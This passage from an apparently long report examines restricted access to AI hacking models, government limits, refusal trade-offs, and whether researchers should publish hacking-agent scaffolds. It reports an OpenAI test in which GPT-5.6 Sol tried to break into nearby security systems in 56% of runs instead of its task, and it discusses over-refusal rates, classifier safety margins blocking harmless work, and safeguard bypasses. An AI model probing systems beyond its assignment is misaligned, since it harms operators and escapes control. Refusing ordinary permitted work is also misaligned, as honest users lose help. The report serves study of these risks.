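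| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced techniques, such as linking several flaws | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completes 95% of the requests in the last row. OpenAI wrote that test, which measures willingness more than skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor in November.

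Blue access raises Astra's completion rate for exploits from 2.4% to 92%, a far bigger change than any scaffold produced in the earlier comparisons. OpenAI's decision to refuse exploit writing to ordinary accounts is also sensible. The dispute over Mythos suggested that strong models have their clearest advantage in this task, so it is the ability that is hardest to get elsewhere.

For individuals, vetting includes a government ID and customer checks like those at banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Without it, their accounts return to ordinary access. The requirement helps protect trusted accounts from theft, since they would be far more useful to an attacker than ordinary ones.

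A vetted user's agent can still misbehave. In one OpenAI test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into nearby security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task. Sol was the model that Blue offered in August with the classifiers removed. Astra made no such attempts, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish how it will behave in other settings. The company advises Daybreak users to isolate their agents, specify which systems they may touch, and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions. Users who run their own scaffold are responsible for most of these precautions.

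### Anthropic's route from partners to the public

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April, it gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

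On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that releasing such a model to everyone would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards. Outside testers, including AISI, had tried to break those safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking requests. But Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

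Anthropic designed Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a small failure then lets through something harmless instead of something dangerous. The margin has little effect on performance in some other fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a benchmark of scientific work by agents, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. The margin presumably hinders security professionals much more, since the classifiers are built to detect the kind of work they ordinarily do.

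Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse across conversations. Some customers have confidential material that they can't leave on another company's servers, so Anthropic plans to let them store the data themselves while its automated checks run on it.

### When governments set the limits

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies could give the US government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). In a less voluntary step later that month, the government restricted access to models from both companies.

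On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

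Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, though this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from ending the order. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

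OpenAI faced a milder restriction. Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners were to get the model, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving customers individually. OpenAI agreed to a short preview on these terms but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as others.

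OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. That makes the delay more useful than a simple wait, but outsiders can't judge how much safer the changes made the model without knowing what they were.

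### Is the head start worth the cost?

The main argument for restricting access is that defenders can repair software before attackers get the same help. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the restriction necessary for this reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, a response to the Mythos announcement. But the head start may have lasted only weeks for the kind of attack tested in The Last Ones. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's April result on that test by May and was on sale by June. The samples were small, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards.

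Restrictions on access can also fail. *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026), a repost of an article from The Verge, mentions that at least a few unauthorised parties got hold of Mythos. It doesn't say what they did with it, so we don't know whether they caused any harm, or how much. Even so, a limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model.

By June, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need such tools. That percentage understates Glasswing's reach, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs it. Vendors are therefore the right group to start with. But a vendor's patch doesn't fix a town hall's badly configured network, which somebody has to examine directly.

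Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers are among those who can register their interest. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* adds training and technical support, which may matter more than the credits. In OpenAI's programme for open-source software, experts reviewed AI findings for 65 projects. Of 1,885 findings, 458 (about a quarter) had led to a patch that the maintainers accepted. A small team with the model but without those experts would have had to sort through the findings itself.

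Refusals also hinder legitimate work outside these programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The trade-off is better measured in biology, where SecureBio's tests for OpenAI found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

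Suppose one in every 1,000 biology requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, safeguards with Astra's rates would block 83 harmful ones and about 4,700 harmless ones, so 98% of refusals would be mistakes. The real percentage may be lower, because everyday questions are probably easier to classify than those in the test. But when nearly all users are honest, most of the people blocked by even a fairly accurate filter will be honest too, which is a strong reason to offer them some way to prove who they are.

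It is less clear who should do the checking. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners and sold access to the model through their cloud services. A neutral body would probably have chosen them too, since so many people use their software. But a small security firm that competes with a partner has reason to worry when a company decides who gets the best tools. The events of June suggest that leaving the choice to officials is no better if they don't have to give reasons. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. For trusted access, such a law could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions, and a right to appeal for anyone a company or the government turns away.

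Any system of restricted access will need regular revision, because a restriction protects less once another company sells the same ability. Anthropic now lets security teams apply for less restricted access to Mythos and to its cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. Access programmes should widen in this way as comparable models spread. Otherwise, restrictions will keep hindering defenders, while attackers can avoid them by using open-weight models, which no provider can monitor.

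## Should scaffolds and other inference-time methods be published?

Nobody can take back a scaffold once its code is on the internet, so researchers who build hacking agents have to decide how much to publish. They can report only their results, describe the general method, or release the code and prompts so that others can run the same agent. Published work covers this whole range, and there are few shared rules about what to release. The choice matters more now that anyone can connect a published scaffold to a strong open-weight model and run it unsupervised, with no provider able to close their account.

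### How scaffolds differ from weights

A scaffold may contain very little to withhold. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 standard tools, a ReAct loop and the public descriptions of 15 known software flaws. With five attempts at each flaw, the agent exploited 87% of them. The scaffold was 91 lines of code and a prompt of 1,056 tokens (less than two pages of text). A leading model's weights, by contrast, are hundreds of billions of numbers that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

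Withholding a scaffold works only until somebody else writes a similar one, whereas withholding weights keeps them from everyone who can't afford the training. Secrecy therefore protects an unusual idea for much longer than an obvious one, which more groups are likely to find. If 20 groups are working on the same problem, and each has an independent 5% chance per month of finding and publishing the same design, the average wait until one of them does so is about a month and a half. With only two groups, it is about ten months.

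Publishing a scaffold can do harm even if attackers could write their own. Attackers adopted ARTEX quickly, which suggests that having a finished scaffold saved them work.

Scaffolds also work with later models. As of April 2024, none of the nine other models that Fang and colleagues tried in the same scaffold, including eight open-weight ones, had exploited any of the flaws. But the scaffold's users can swap in a better model every few months, and its developers would be unable to stop them.

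The only effective time to withhold a scaffold is before there is evidence of harm, because copies may be everywhere by the time it is clearly dangerous with a model that anyone can download. But withholding it has immediate drawbacks, since other researchers can't check the work and defenders can't use it. The benefit is also uncertain, because later models may do as well without the scaffold. In Liu and Han's comparisons, a minimal scaffold did about as well as an elaborate one with recent models, so a design that compensated for GPT-4's weaknesses could add nothing in 2026.

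### What researchers have released

In early 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois withheld the details of their hacking agents. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) describes the overall method but omits specific code and detailed instructions, following what it calls common practice in security, to allow time to put protections in place. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing. Fang and colleagues, from the same group, left their prompt out of the public paper for ethical reasons but offered it to people who asked.

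In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues also withheld their code and prompts because OpenAI had asked for confidentiality. They built a team in which a planning agent sends specialist agents to look for flaws not described to them. On 14 flaws, the team succeeded 18% of the time in a single attempt, 4.3 times the rate of a single GPT-4 agent. With five attempts, the team's rate was 42%, only twice the single agent's. An attacker without the team scaffold could have made up some of the difference by giving the single agent more attempts. The paper explains the team's structure, so withholding the code would slow down a skilled reader but not hide the main idea.

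Others have released their work in full, including Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, who published the prototype, all the raw logs and the analysis with *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). Happe and Cito argue that security tools are always dual-use and that open ones ultimately make everyone safer, a view they describe as the consensus among security researchers.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a narrower reason for promising to publish its prompts. It argues that they would help developers more than attackers because they use well-known structures and keywords. The argument shows that publication would do little harm, but not that it would do much good, since attackers and defenders could both easily write such prompts themselves.

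A staged release is a compromise. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, leaves out the names of the affected products and the details needed to reproduce the attacks. The researchers told the maintainers before publishing and plan to release more once protections are available or an agreed date has passed. This works well when the danger comes from particular flaws that someone can fix, but less well for a general hacking scaffold, because it can also exploit future flaws and waiting therefore doesn't make it safe to release.

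*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, audited 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 that present autonomous hacking agents. Of these, 21 released their code, and another 6 printed the attack prompts without the full code. Only 4 said they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not mention whether the code was available, so readers can't tell whether any of those researchers kept it private out of caution.

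The audit also found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, while 15% reported a concrete step against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Nearly all (91%) described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network, but these do not prevent misuse by others who obtain the code. Only two papers pointed out that better models would make their agents more dangerous.

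### Defensive systems and evaluation tools

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, required finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to make their systems open source, and announced this before the result. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that four of the seven finalists released their systems the day DARPA announced the results, with the others due within weeks. The agency's director said defenders needed the tools immediately because attackers were already using AI.

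In the final, the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The systems have to prove a flaw is real before they repair it, and that part of their work is useful to attackers too. Still, defenders get more from the complete system, because attackers have no use for the patches.

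But release did not lead to widespread use. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* explains that the systems were hard to apply to open-source projects because their infrastructure was incompatible and nobody maintained them long term. The winning team, which includes Georgia Tech researchers, has since built a common framework called OSS-CRS and adapted its own system to run on ordinary machines, including laptops. Large scaffolds are evidently much less portable than Fang and colleagues' 91 lines. Maintainers need a tool that works every week, so poor portability is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, who may need a tool to work only once.

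Evaluators have their own reason to publish scaffolds. METR (2024) provided baseline agents alongside its testing guidance and expected AI companies to have significantly better ones. If METR is right, the companies learn little from the published agents, but outside evaluators get a starting point.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that publishing what agents can and can't do reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also attracts more investment in agents. He would also publish small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the test results. But good elicitation and good capability research can be the same work. An evaluator who spends months improving a scaffold to see what a model can do, and then publishes the scaffold, has also made the model more capable for everyone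 else.

One argument for publishing is that somebody will find the improvement anyway, and it is better to find it while models are weak than to find many all at once when they are strong. This is persuasive if scaffolds offer a limited number of easy gains, but if each discovery leads to more, publishing early mainly speeds up capability progress.

### Which proposals are in use?

In the 2023 study that Epoch AI summarised, Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test models with the best available enhancements, leave a safety buffer, and monitor how customers use a model so that they can block risky enhancements with feature restrictions or usage limits. They also wanted governments to extend their rules beyond training. They did not propose restricting publication, and they left open how to identify a dangerous new enhancement quickly and how to stop people from applying it.

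Later proposals concern researchers' own conduct. Happe and Cito want ethics statements to consider what future models will do with the same code, and papers to include advice for defenders. They also propose that researchers who bypass a model's safeguards tell its developer and allow time for a fix. In nine of the papers Happe and Cito audited, researchers had bypassed safeguards, and none reported telling the developer.

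| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Test models with the best scaffolds and leave a margin | In some developers' policies |
| Monitor customers and block dangerous enhancements | In use for closed models, impossible for downloaded ones |
| Extend rules beyond training | Partial: the EU's code asks model developers to test with scaffolds |
| Review ethics before a paper appears | Adopted by six leading security conferences |
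| Consider future models in that review | Proposed by Happe and Cito |
| Notify developers about bypassed safeguards | Some researchers have reported dangerous abilities, but there is no common practice for bypasses |
| Give code only to approved people | Individual researchers' decisions |

The clearest change is in conference rules. All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements, but only USENIX Security always requires authors to describe how they reduced the risks or list those they left in place. Happe and Cito suspect that authors will comply by describing possible harms without doing more to prevent them. Conferences also have little control over preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal review. In the audit, 68% of the 19 papers found through a separate search for preprints released code or prompts, compared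 with 40% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

Giving code only to approved people resembles tiered access to models, but it offers less control. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, whereas a researcher who shares a scaffold has to hand over a copy. If 50 people receive it and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. The researcher also can't see what recipients do with it. Restricted sharing therefore makes most sense for a small group over a short period, for example while maintainers repair the flaws the scaffold found.

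### Open-weight models and the shrinking delay

As long as a scaffold needs a closed model, the model's provider can refuse requests or detect misuse, but this protection is lost if the scaffold works with an open-weight model. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and that people who have the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse. Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests even without such changes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI.

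Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out in November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

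The delay seems longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 would be level with the closed models of about March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared, though the estimate is too rough to show whether it matches Mythos. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on individual hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, where an agent has to keep a long attack going.

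The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar problems than Raschka's three-month figure suggests.

The June security newsletter *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business, agrees with Western cyber agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That goes too far if it means that restrictions achieve nothing, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about six months, there is time to repair a lot of software. But a researcher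 who tests an attack scaffold only on today's best closed model should still expect people to be able to run it unsupervised, at similar strength, once open models catch up to that level.

### Does the cost of running open models limit the danger?

Ord expects high inference costs to limit the misuse of open weights, except by people who need only a few successes. Current prices suggest that this exception covers much hacking.

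AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the price of the closed Claude models it resembled. For the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run with 98 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost at most $216. These are small sums for someone attacking a single company, but GLM-5.2 did not complete the attack.

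Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per success. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. They gave the model a strong clue about where each flaw was, so the result provides little evidence that it can find unknown flaws.

It does reveal a weakness in Ord's argument, because the attacker pays per exploit rather than per victim. If someone uses a $1,000 exploit against 10,000 people who haven't updated their browsers, the AI cost is 10 cents per person. Ord's argument works better when every target needs its own long run. Trying GLM-5.2's $46 run on 2,250 organisations would cost about $103,500, which a state could easily afford but many criminals could not risk.

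These prices are for hosted services, whose operators could in principle watch for misuse. Someone who wants to avoid that supervision has to buy or rent enough hardware to run a very large model. That will deter some beginners, but it is a weak barrier against an organised group, which can use the same machines for many attacks.

Researchers could use open-weight models to decide whether withholding a scaffold is worthwhile. Before publishing, they could run the best open model in their scaffold and in an ordinary coding agent, on the same isolated tasks with the same budget. If the model does equally well in both, keeping the code secret protects almost nobody. If it does much better in the new scaffold, there is a good case for publishing the result first and holding back the code while defenders prepare. The answer could change with the next open model, so researchers who withhold the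 code would need to repeat the test, though no one can withdraw code once it is published.
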